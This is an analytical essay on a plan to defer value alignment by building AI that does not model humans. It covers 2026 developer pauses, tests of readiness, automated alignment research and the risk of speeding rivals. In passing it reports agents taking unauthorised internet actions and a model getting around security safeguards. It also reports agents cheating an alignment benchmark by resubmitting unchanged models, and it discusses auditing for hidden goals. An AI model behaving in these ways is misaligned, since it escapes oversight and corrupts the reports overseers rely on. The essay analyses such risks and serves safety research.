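A limit on computing power cannot simply replace the ban on modelling humans, because it would stop systems that obey the ban as well as those that break it. Governments could instead cap computing power for everyone but let systems that do not model humans exceed the cap in one jointly inspected facility. Inspectors would do the difficult work of examining data and weights only at that facility, and elsewhere they would only count chips. This arrangement would concentrate the most capable work in a single institution and so create a danger of misuse.

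### Restraint in 2026

The pledges, pauses and agreements of 2026 showed how much restraint the leading developers would accept for safety. None of them concerned human modelling, so they are evidence about competition but not about support for the deferral plan.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic thus made its restraint depend on something close to Shah's second condition.

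An article in Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer that expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". A developer should reason this way in the game with penalties, but an expectation is weaker than a promise. OpenAI's charter does promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

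Competition law is a further obstacle. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), people at the leading companies worry that working with competitors could bring antitrust scrutiny. A joint pause is especially awkward because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products.

*Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that over the summer both companies temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, or training by reward, after agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September an internal OpenAI model got around security safeguards and gained internet access, and that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models.

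On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's next delay, which did not follow an incident. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects.

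The delay was partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time, although Anthropic said it would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing less than two weeks before the announcement, so it could afford a pause better than most companies.

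These pauses had real costs, which both companies acknowledged. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps in September. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and speed, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI followed. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

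The evaluators could be the start of an inspection system, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given them full employee-like access, partly to protect its intellectual property. Inspectors looking for human models would need at least that much access.

In November Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger the public.

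More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, according to IFP, an American think tank. They asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, though the letter did not bind their employers.

In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, adds that agreement might be hard to reach. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said the direction of Amodei's plan was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). But Hassabis had handed over leadership of the laboratory in August.

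His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less inclined to slow down. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, quotes him saying "being at the frontier is priority zero". The article appeared on the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. Kavukcuoglu promised to keep people in charge of AI systems that help build their successors, but this does not commit Google to any delay.

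OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and argues that continued human control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit its capability. OpenAI wants companies to agree on thresholds, measured partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal names no first limit, no verifier and no consequence for a company that breaks the rules. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's perplexity figures, because they come from its internal code. These problems are a warning for the deferral plan, because the absence of human models is much harder to measure than perplexity, which is a single number.

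In June, OpenAI argued in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that no single company should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should make the rules. In September, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. A company that ignored the accord would face no legal penalty, so the payoff of 5 in the game does not change.

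Trump also opposed a slowdown. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* reports that he warned tighter safety rules could give China an advantage.

The United States and China nevertheless agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue talking. The channel does not limit what either country builds. IFP recommends that the two governments use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Doing so would be the first real move towards Shah's first condition. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for an agreement like theirs does not yet exist.

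By early December, two of the leading companies had accepted delays of weeks, mostly after accidents, while a third was trying to overtake them. A three-year restricted phase would last 26 times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay, and every leading system the developer built would lack a useful ability.

### The case for restraining alone

A developer might still have good reasons to adopt the restriction before its rivals do. If it built a well-funded system without human models and published the results, its rivals would no longer have to guess the size of the safety tax. A low tax would make it easier to propose that others adopt the restriction too. Even if the tax proved too high for the plan to work, the results would save others from negotiating over it.

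Amodei calls a broader version of this argument the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the effect is stronger when the company setting the example is in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. thezvi objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that those practices are still inadequate.

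A human-model-free project would avoid part of this difficulty, because it could set an example in technical work without having the best general assistant. But recruits would probably find the project less attractive if its systems kept falling behind.

Going first would also give governments a tested option if they later decided to coordinate. They would need a working definition of a human model, tests that different laboratories could repeat, and a rough estimate of how often those tests fail. Developing these after a crisis might take years. A developer that had already let outsiders try to get human models past its checks could tell negotiators what inspectors miss.

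A developer that keeps the restriction would also add less risk. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 22.6 per cent. If one of them cuts its own chance to 1 per cent by keeping the restriction, the total falls to 19.4 per cent. This is a large benefit, and the developer needs nobody else's permission to achieve it.

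The benefit depends on how the other developers respond. Customers, researchers and influence over regulation might move to less careful companies, and the restricted developer's discoveries might help those companies too. If the risk from each of the other four developers rose from 5 to 6 per cent, the total risk would be 22.7 per cent, slightly higher than before any developer adopted the restriction.

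The two versions of the game suggest when setting an example is likely to work. Under the original payoffs, a rival that sees another developer keep the restriction does best to decline it and take the payoff of 5. With penalties, or enough shared fear of an accident, the same example can raise the rival's confidence above one half and make restraint its best reply. Unilateral restraint therefore complements work on monitoring and penalties but cannot replace it.

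A developer could give a small share of its computers to a project on AI systems that do not model humans, and so get the demonstration and the tested checks without restricting all its work. This seems the most sensible way to begin. It would not count as the restricted phase, because it would not make the developer's other systems any safer. If the project lost its computers whenever a rival released a stronger model, the developer would learn early that it could not keep the far more demanding restriction on all its work.

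## Knowing what the postponement waits for

A developer that asks its rivals to leave models of humans out of their systems has to tell them for how long. Without a test agreed beforehand for when to stop waiting, commercial interests will probably determine when the postponement ends. A developer that is losing customers can argue that its alignment tools are now good enough, while one that has a monopoly can argue that they need more work.

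### Four signs of readiness

At least four developments would make value alignment safer to attempt. The tests in the table are rough proposals, but outsiders could observe the result of each.

| Development | Observable test | Could a human-model-free system help? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that reliably read a model's reasoning | Auditors find goals that another team has hidden in some models, without knowing which | Partly, by developing tools on networks trained on games or physics |
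| A theory of agents and values | Predictions about the goals of new, stronger systems, written down before training, come true | With proofs, but not with definitions |
| More capable human researchers | They find unpublished flaws in alignment proposals more often than today's best researchers do | With scanners and genetics, but not with judging the result |
| Institutions able to decide slowly | One has held up a valuable project for a year because a reviewer objected | Hardly, except with monitoring devices |

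The restricted phase already needs tools that show whether a system is reasoning about people. Ending the phase requires better tools, which can distinguish honest reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning. If Garrabrant was right that making this distinction is hopeless, those tools will never arrive, and readiness to end the phase will have to come from one of the other developments.

If auditors examine 300 models with hidden goals and miss none, they can be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than about 1 per cent of such goals. This test covers only the kinds of goal that people think of hiding, so a developer should also count how often its audits warned of misbehaviour that later occurred. Audits in 2026 did badly by this measure. After reviewing its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing had not warned of misalignment that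 severe.

A theory of agents would predict what goals a training method produces and how those goals change as a system becomes more capable. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the risk of extinction from AI, says researchers are nowhere near a theory that links a system's behaviour in training to its behaviour once it could seize power. The most important test of such a theory would happen only once, when a system had that chance, so successes on weaker systems would be incomplete evidence.

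A theory of values is even harder to test. Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, warns against solving philosophical problems under a deadline and building the answers into an AI, especially when most professional philosophers think the answers are wrong. A reader asked how seriously to take that majority. Outsiders can at least observe whether philosophers agree, and philosophers agree very little on the foundations of ethics.

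A system that does not model humans could prove theorems in either theory once people had supplied the definitions, but those definitions are still missing. Nobody has yet defined the "logical mutual information" that Garrabrant wanted for detecting human models. If the developer also forbids reasoning about agency, as Shah advised, the system cannot work on a theory of agents.

Dai long ago proposed producing more capable researchers, by cloning or embryo selection, and delaying AI until they grew up. In the discussion of Dai's 2025 essay, Steve Byrnes replied that today's geniuses mostly don't work on alignment and have probably done more to advance dangerous AI than alignment. He argued that having more of them would speed up both kinds of work, so the world would reach the same outcome sooner. Selecting for personality as well as intelligence might help, but Byrnes said the science to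 do it did not exist yet.

His objection is a good reason to test researchers' judgment about AI safety instead of their intelligence. Examiners could collect alignment proposals with serious flaws, keep the flaws secret, and see who finds them. A restricted system could help build brain scanners or analyse genomes, although one that predicts temperament from DNA would come close to modelling humans. Both routes are slow. Nobody has fully emulated even a worm, and an embryo selected today would not become a researcher before the late 2040s.

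MIRI's 2017 account of an adequate AGI project included an institutional requirement, "trustworthy command". In the discussion of *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, MIRI said everyone in the chain of command should understand the danger, and non-technical leaders should be unable to interfere if the technical leaders needed to delete the code or abort the project. MIRI also wanted enough moral humility not to carry out every idea that sounded good. The delays of 2026 lasted weeks, so no leading developer has come close to meeting the one-year test.

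The first three developments can partly replace one another, since capable enough researchers might produce the tools and the theory. These three cannot replace the fourth, because a failed test makes no difference unless somebody has the authority to act on it.

### The work STEM AI cannot do

Hubinger's assessment of STEM AI suggests that the restricted phase might speed up everything except the alignment work it is meant to make time for. Developers may want their first advanced AI to help them align the second, and Hubinger thought that STEM AI would do poorly at this. It is the only one of his eleven proposals that cannot be used for alignment work, because its safety depends on not modeling people.

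Some alignment problems, such as tracing how a network computes its answers, arise even in systems that know nothing about people. An AI that does not model humans could study how a Go network plans its moves, and people could then try the same methods on a language model. But nothing in a Go network resembles flattery or a false promise, so the methods might fail on the language model behaviors that people need them to explain.

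Hubinger suggested that developers could get round the problem by concentrating STEM AI on technology that might assist alignment indirectly, such as brain emulation, although he called it "quite unclear" whether this was possible or would help much. Of the indirect routes, emulation would help the most, because emulated researchers could think about human values without any machine having to model them, but it is also the furthest from working.

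AI that does mathematics would help less. Suppose a ten-year alignment project is 30 per cent proofs, 20 per cent code and engineering, and 50 per cent deciding what to prove, what the experiments mean and what people want. A system that could do all the proofs instantly would shorten the project to seven years, and one that could also do the engineering instantly would shorten it to five. That is valuable, but the remaining five years would go to the questions where people are most likely to make mistakes without noticing.

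Verified software would make the researchers' work more secure, but they would still have to work out what to build. More computing power would let them run more experiments, but cheap chips also help anyone who wants to train an unsafe system. In Garrabrant's imaginary universe, unlimited computing power solved the problem by running a vast tree of simulated people. Without simulated people, the extra power may do more harm than good.

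Money might help more than any of these except emulation. Hubinger thought that progress in fields like protein folding or nanotechnology could bring enormous economic gains, and perhaps a large enough advantage to allow heavy investment in aligning other kinds of AI. That money would have to go to human researchers or to AI systems that model humans.

### Using AI that models humans to study alignment

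The main alternative to waiting is to have general language models do alignment research now. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described agents working on how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each, they picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

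Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor. The monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Each approved method trained the target model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program then scored the model. The agents posted their results and code to a shared forum, where the others could build on them.

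Each method was scored on the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result, using the geometric mean of its shares on three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third scores 40 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. This discourages agents from neglecting the hardest test.

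Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and usually in conversations another AI had invented to provoke the misbehaviour.

Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. Starting new groups of agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

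The comparison favoured the agents because people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50 and the measurements had a standard deviation of 5, the luckiest would appear to score about 63. On deception, six researchers' ideas closed 20 per cent of the gap on average, while the agents closed 85 per cent. But Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues see the result mainly as support for dividing the work, with people choosing the measurements and refining what the agents find.

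The check for damaged abilities was also loose. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. They still passed because the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A review of 1,601 methods found 39 that involved cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score.

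In the part of the study closest to the plan's eventual problem, a weaker model improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already received some of that training, and Sonnet 5 optimised for the same kind of simulated conversation that produced the final scores. Nobody tested whether the improvements would last through long training on other tasks.

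On Anthropic's blog, the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's own title is more accurate because it has "well-characterized" instead of "reliably". Agents cannot improve a score for a failure that nobody knows how to measure, and they get far fewer attempts at fixing a failure that appears only after days of work.

### Research that people cannot check

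In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute explained why success on measurable problems might not carry over to other problems. Their paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. The researchers worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of tests implies about a system that nobody can safely test in the situations that matter.

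Another is combining evidence. Suppose ten studies suggest that a new system is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If the chances are independent, all ten will be misleading about once in ten million cases. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, they will all be misleading at least 5 per cent of the time. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

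Training on human approval also leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, which is close to Kumar and Garrabrant's point about independent audits. This is a problem for the deferral plan, because most alignment research requires the systems whose work is hardest for people to audit.

Bowkis and colleagues do not assume that the agents deliberately sabotage anything. MIRI objects more broadly that plans to align superintelligence with the help of unaligned AI are unsound, because the work is too complex to entrust to such systems.

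Automated research could still weaken the case for waiting by improving the chance of success for a developer who tries now. In the earlier illustration, the restricted phase needed a 21 per cent chance of buying real time to be worthwhile. Raising the developer's chance of success now from 40 to 50 per cent increases that threshold to 46 per cent if the chances of later success stay the same. If automated research also raises both of those later chances by ten percentage points, the threshold is only 23 per cent.

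The effect therefore depends on whether people who wait can use the same agents, and they probably can. The restriction covers only the most capable systems, so a developer could keep using models like Opus 4.8 for alignment work while declining to build stronger systems that model humans. This also answers much of Hubinger's objection, since the restricted system would no longer have to do the alignment research itself. The danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe remains, as does the risk that the phase keeps the agents at a level where they can handle only the measurable problems.

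### What successors can decide

Forethought's *Which questions can't we punt?* offers a way to sort the remaining questions. It recommends working first on decisions people will face before AI multiplies their capacity for strategic research a hundredfold. That point is about five years away by its guess, with a range from 1.5 to 15. It recommends postponing most questions about later periods, including how to align superintelligence, how to govern space, and exactly how companies should respond when an AI reports on its own welfare.

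This supports the general idea of deferral, but the plan would give the people who take up the problem later less help than Forethought expects. Forethought thinks they will be better equipped largely because AI will do much of the thinking. A system that does not model humans could not study how governments or companies behave, so during the restricted phase that extra thinking would have to come from people and older language models.

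The first developers settle some questions by acting, even when those questions seem to belong to their successors. Once the design of a self-copying machine is public, or one company has been allowed to control the machine, successors can no longer decide whether that should happen. They can still decide what people would want on reflection, as long as nobody has locked in an answer. A group that has completed a decisive task will also find it easy to decide who may judge the next step. The developer therefore has to settle the readiness tests, and who applies them, before the restricted phase begins.

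The essay makes an exception for basic concepts. AI may learn to do research within an existing framework before it can devise a better one, in which case a confused idea of "values" or "agent" could shape an enormous amount of automated work. The essay also recommends a low-effort first attempt at most questions that can wait, in case postponing them was a mistake. A developer following the deferral plan would therefore keep a small team on value learning throughout the restricted phase. If that team kept finding that its questions depended on choices the operators had already made, the developer would know that it had postponed the wrong things.

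### MIRI's turn towards a halt

MIRI once came close to proposing the deferral plan, but it has changed its mind about how to gain time for value alignment. According to one participant in the discussion of Dai's essay, MIRI switched around 2016 from designing an AI that would pursue humanity's values directly to designing a minimal science-and-engineering AI. That system would stabilise the world, and a team of people, probably uploaded, would then solve the full problem. Participants disagreed about whether MIRI ever meant to build either system itself.

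By 2024 MIRI had given up on this order of events. It announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that public communication and policy had become its top priority. MIRI had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

MIRI now wants nobody to build superintelligence at least until there is a scientific consensus that doing so would not destroy humanity. It thinks the necessary research could take several generations. In the meantime, it wants governments to create an "off switch" by tracking AI hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. MIRI still wants to postpone the hardest part of alignment, but it looks to governments to provide the time without help from a powerful AI.

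MIRI gives a reason to distrust a scientific consensus, although one is easy to observe. It believes that very few experts can recognise a safe solution, and that many people have strong incentives to exaggerate the promise of their favourite proposals. A survey of the whole field could therefore suggest readiness too early, while a panel of the few experts MIRI trusts might never declare it.

Dai thinks MIRI's original plan was a mistake even given what people knew at the time. He objects that it relied on MIRI's controversial theory of ethics, would have given a small group enormous power, and lacked the consent of most of the world. He also thinks it encouraged others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. His most important objection for a developer deciding when to stop waiting is that a small team could never have been justifiably confident that it had found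 every hidden problem. A careful team would therefore never have switched the system on, which would have made the plan pointless, and a team that did switch it on would have been reckless.

Byrnes answered that the plan's supporters always knew it was very bad but believed every alternative was worse. He expected a large international project to have most of the same faults. The plan therefore has to be compared with its alternatives, and Dai's alternative, a pause while people become wiser, has to be feasible.

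The deferral plan avoids part of the criticism because it postpones the theory of ethics. Dai said he would emphasise that part less when criticising a limited system, and would instead emphasise that such a system has no good task to perform.

His objection about hidden problems applies fully to both the restricted system and the decision to stop waiting. He points to cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs, invited everyone to attack them, and discovered years later that an assumption was wrong. Another participant replied that experts can still build systems that are probably quite secure if they state the conditions. Either way, a team working in secret would lose most of the checking that cryptographers rely on. A developer could keep the system secret but publish its readiness tests years before needing them, so that outsiders had time to find ways an unsafe system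 could pass.

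## Whether the restricted phase buys time or uses it up

A developer that waits for these signs of readiness is counting on the restricted phase to give researchers more time. But the phase could leave them with less, because a powerful technical system produces results that also help rivals build dangerous AI.

### How long, how fast and how much delay

The time gained from the restricted phase depends on how long the phase lasts, how much its results speed up work on dangerous systems elsewhere, and how long the decisive task delays those systems.

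Suppose rivals are four years from a dangerous system and the restricted phase lasts two years. If the phase does not affect them, they have two years to go when it ends. If its results make the field move 1.5 times as fast, the rivals make three years of progress in those two years and have only one to go. The decisive task must then delay them by more than a year for the plan to gain any time.

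For a phase of *T* years in which the field moves *s* times as fast as it otherwise would, and a task that delays rivals by *D* years, the gain is

*D* − (*s* − 1)*T*.

The table shows the delay at which the gain is zero, if rivals start four years away.

| Speed of the field | One-year phase | Two-year phase | Three-year phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
| 1.25 times | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
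| 1.5 times | 6 months | 12 months | Rivals finish first |
| 2 times | 12 months | Rivals finish as the phase ends | Rivals finish first |

In a two-year phase, a task that delays rivals by six months gains time only if the field moves less than 1.25 times as fast as it otherwise would. If the task delays them by 18 months, the limit rises to 1.75 times. If rivals finish before the task is done, it comes too late to help.

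The formula assumes that the field returns to its old speed when the phase ends, which is optimistic because nobody can take back a published algorithm. If the field keeps moving 1.5 times as fast after a two-year phase, the rivals' last year of progress takes eight months, and the task has to delay them by 16 months to break even. The earlier comparison between trying now and waiting reduced all of this to one number, the chance that the phase buys real time.

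Alignment research might speed up too. If it also went 1.5 times as fast during the two years, researchers would complete four years' worth of work before the rivals finish, the same amount as without the phase. But faster chips would not speed up legislatures, which would have three years to prepare instead of four. Alignment research probably would not keep pace either, because a system that does not model humans can take over only part of it.

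### How results reach rivals

Faster training code can spread most quickly, since a rival that obtains it can use it the same week. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of performance, and they spread through papers and employees who change jobs. Better chips help everyone who can buy them, but a new design takes years to reach data centres, so most of its effect might come after the restricted phase.

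Electricity is only a few per cent of the cost of training a leading model. Cheaper energy would therefore matter mainly where companies cannot get enough power.

Success also attracts money and talented people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which more capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computing, which makes AI more capable. They note that outside investors finance most of the AI companies' spending. A spectacular result from a restricted system could therefore raise money for rival systems before anyone had sold a product based on that result. Hubinger hoped that such successes would pay for alignment research, but investors may prefer whichever company promises the most capable general system.

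Gains in training efficiency can be converted into time. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Using the lower figure for computing, we can multiply the two trends to get a twelvefold improvement a year. At that rate, doubling training efficiency is worth a little over three months of progress. The results of the restricted phase would have to make training about twelve times as efficient to bring dangerous systems a full year closer.

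This conversion treats better algorithms and more computing power as interchangeable, which is not quite right because some algorithms bring large gains only in very large training runs.

### Measured speed-ups

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models, is one of the best-documented cases. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. Language models propose changes to the program, and the evaluator runs and scores each result. The best correct programs go into a database, which supplies the starting points for the next round. Selection also preserves some variety so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

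Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling rule found this way recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The system also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a forthcoming TPU, Google's AI chip. It sped up one of Gemini's matrix-multiplication kernels, or low-level routines, by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

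The last two figures imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5 per cent. On the scale above, a 1 per cent saving in training time equals a day and a half of progress. Such gains compound, but it would take about seventy of them to double efficiency.

By May 2026 the gains were spreading. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the agent as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. The agent took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These claims come from the company that sells the tool and from its customers, and they presumably leave out failed attempts.

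Anthropic's figures look far more dramatic. According to *When AI builds itself*, the company asks each new model to speed up the code for training a small AI model as much as possible, as long as the code still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

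The test is better evidence of how quickly models have improved at this kind of work than of how much faster anyone can now train a leading model. Making real training runs 52 times as efficient would equal 19 months of progress, but Anthropic warns against reading the result that way, because the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

### What a restricted system could reproduce

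AlphaEvolve and Claude both rely on models trained on human writing, so neither could serve as the restricted system. But some of their gains do not seem to require modelling humans. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve with AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system that used a specialised network trained by reinforcement learning. AlphaTensor searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of the arithmetic in AI training. For four-by-four matrices, it found improvements only in binary arithmetic, whereas AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that Google DeepMind says beat the best known method, which dated from 1969.

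In 2023 another DeepMind system, AlphaDev, learned by trial and error to write short sorting routines in machine instructions. Programmers added the routines to a standard library for C++.

A restricted system could probably reproduce gains in kernels, circuits and chip layouts, where a program can score every attempt. It would be much worse at messy work on a large codebase. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours, which would have taken a person two or three days. A system without human models could test settings one by one but could not read the text the engineer provided.

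This is awkward for the deferral plan because the work that best suits a restricted system includes some of the work that most directly helps rivals train AI. The problem would be worse if the system found a better learning algorithm, because nobody knows of a nearby limit on how good such algorithms can get. Agents have discovered a new learning rule from their own experience of Atari games, which suggests that finding one does not require human data.

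### Bottlenecks

None of this is likely to make the whole field move 1.5 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause "growth spurts", in which it quickly improves the parts of training it is good at, and progress then stalls because the other parts limit the overall speed. A kernel that already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can at best double in speed. Suppose that training has two steps of 50 hours each and that AI makes one of them ten times as fast. The total falls from 100 hours to 55. A second tenfold improvement to the same step only reduces it to 50.5.

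Organisations run into the same limit. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but human review of the code became a bottleneck. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI helps AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, progress keeps accelerating in this way if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

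To see how close the field is to the threshold, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 Anthropic model that scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI multiplied their output by about four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold, and the researchers' estimate was probably too high.

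The gap may be closing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising, though they call their calculation very rough.

The calculation gives some reassurance about runaway progress, but the deferral plan can lose time even without runaway progress. A constant speed of 1.5 is enough to cause that loss.

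A restricted system could also ease the bottlenecks themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work apart from the final training runs. If a shortage of computing holds researchers back, better chips and faster kernels would relieve it. A field-wide factor of 1.5 seems too high for a restricted system that only improves kernels, but quite possible for one that designs much better chips or discovers new learning algorithms.

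### A vulnerable world

Hubinger warned of a danger other than speed: STEM AI might create a "vulnerable world", in which its technology makes advanced AI much easier to build but no more likely to be aligned.

He took the term from Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and a few people would have used the bomb whatever the punishment.

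According to the hypothesis, technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he did not claim that it is true.

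Advanced AI could also cause a disaster that no one intended. Bostrom's categories include technologies that people use because they wrongly believe the benefits exceed the risks. An AI system deployed by a team that mistakenly thought the system was aligned would fit this category.

Cheaper training makes such mistakes more likely because more organisations are able to make them. Suppose ten organisations can afford to build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is just under 10 per cent. If better chips and algorithms increase the number of organisations to 200, that chance rises to 87 per cent.

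More efficient algorithms would also undermine agreements that limit computing power. If an algorithm needs only a tenth as much computing, a developer can stay well below a limit that inspectors had thought safe. A restricted system used to develop such algorithms could therefore undermine an agreement that it was also meant to help verify. Bostrom also noted that one developer's caution with a new technology helps little if less careful developers soon follow.

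### Choosing protective tasks

Bostrom argues that a general ability to protect a vulnerable world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. He thinks steering technology has only limited promise but is still worth attempting through *differential technological development*, or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order matters. For example, a vaccine is much more useful before an epidemic than after it. When the protective technology cannot come first, the aim is to shorten the time between the dangerous technology and the protection against it.

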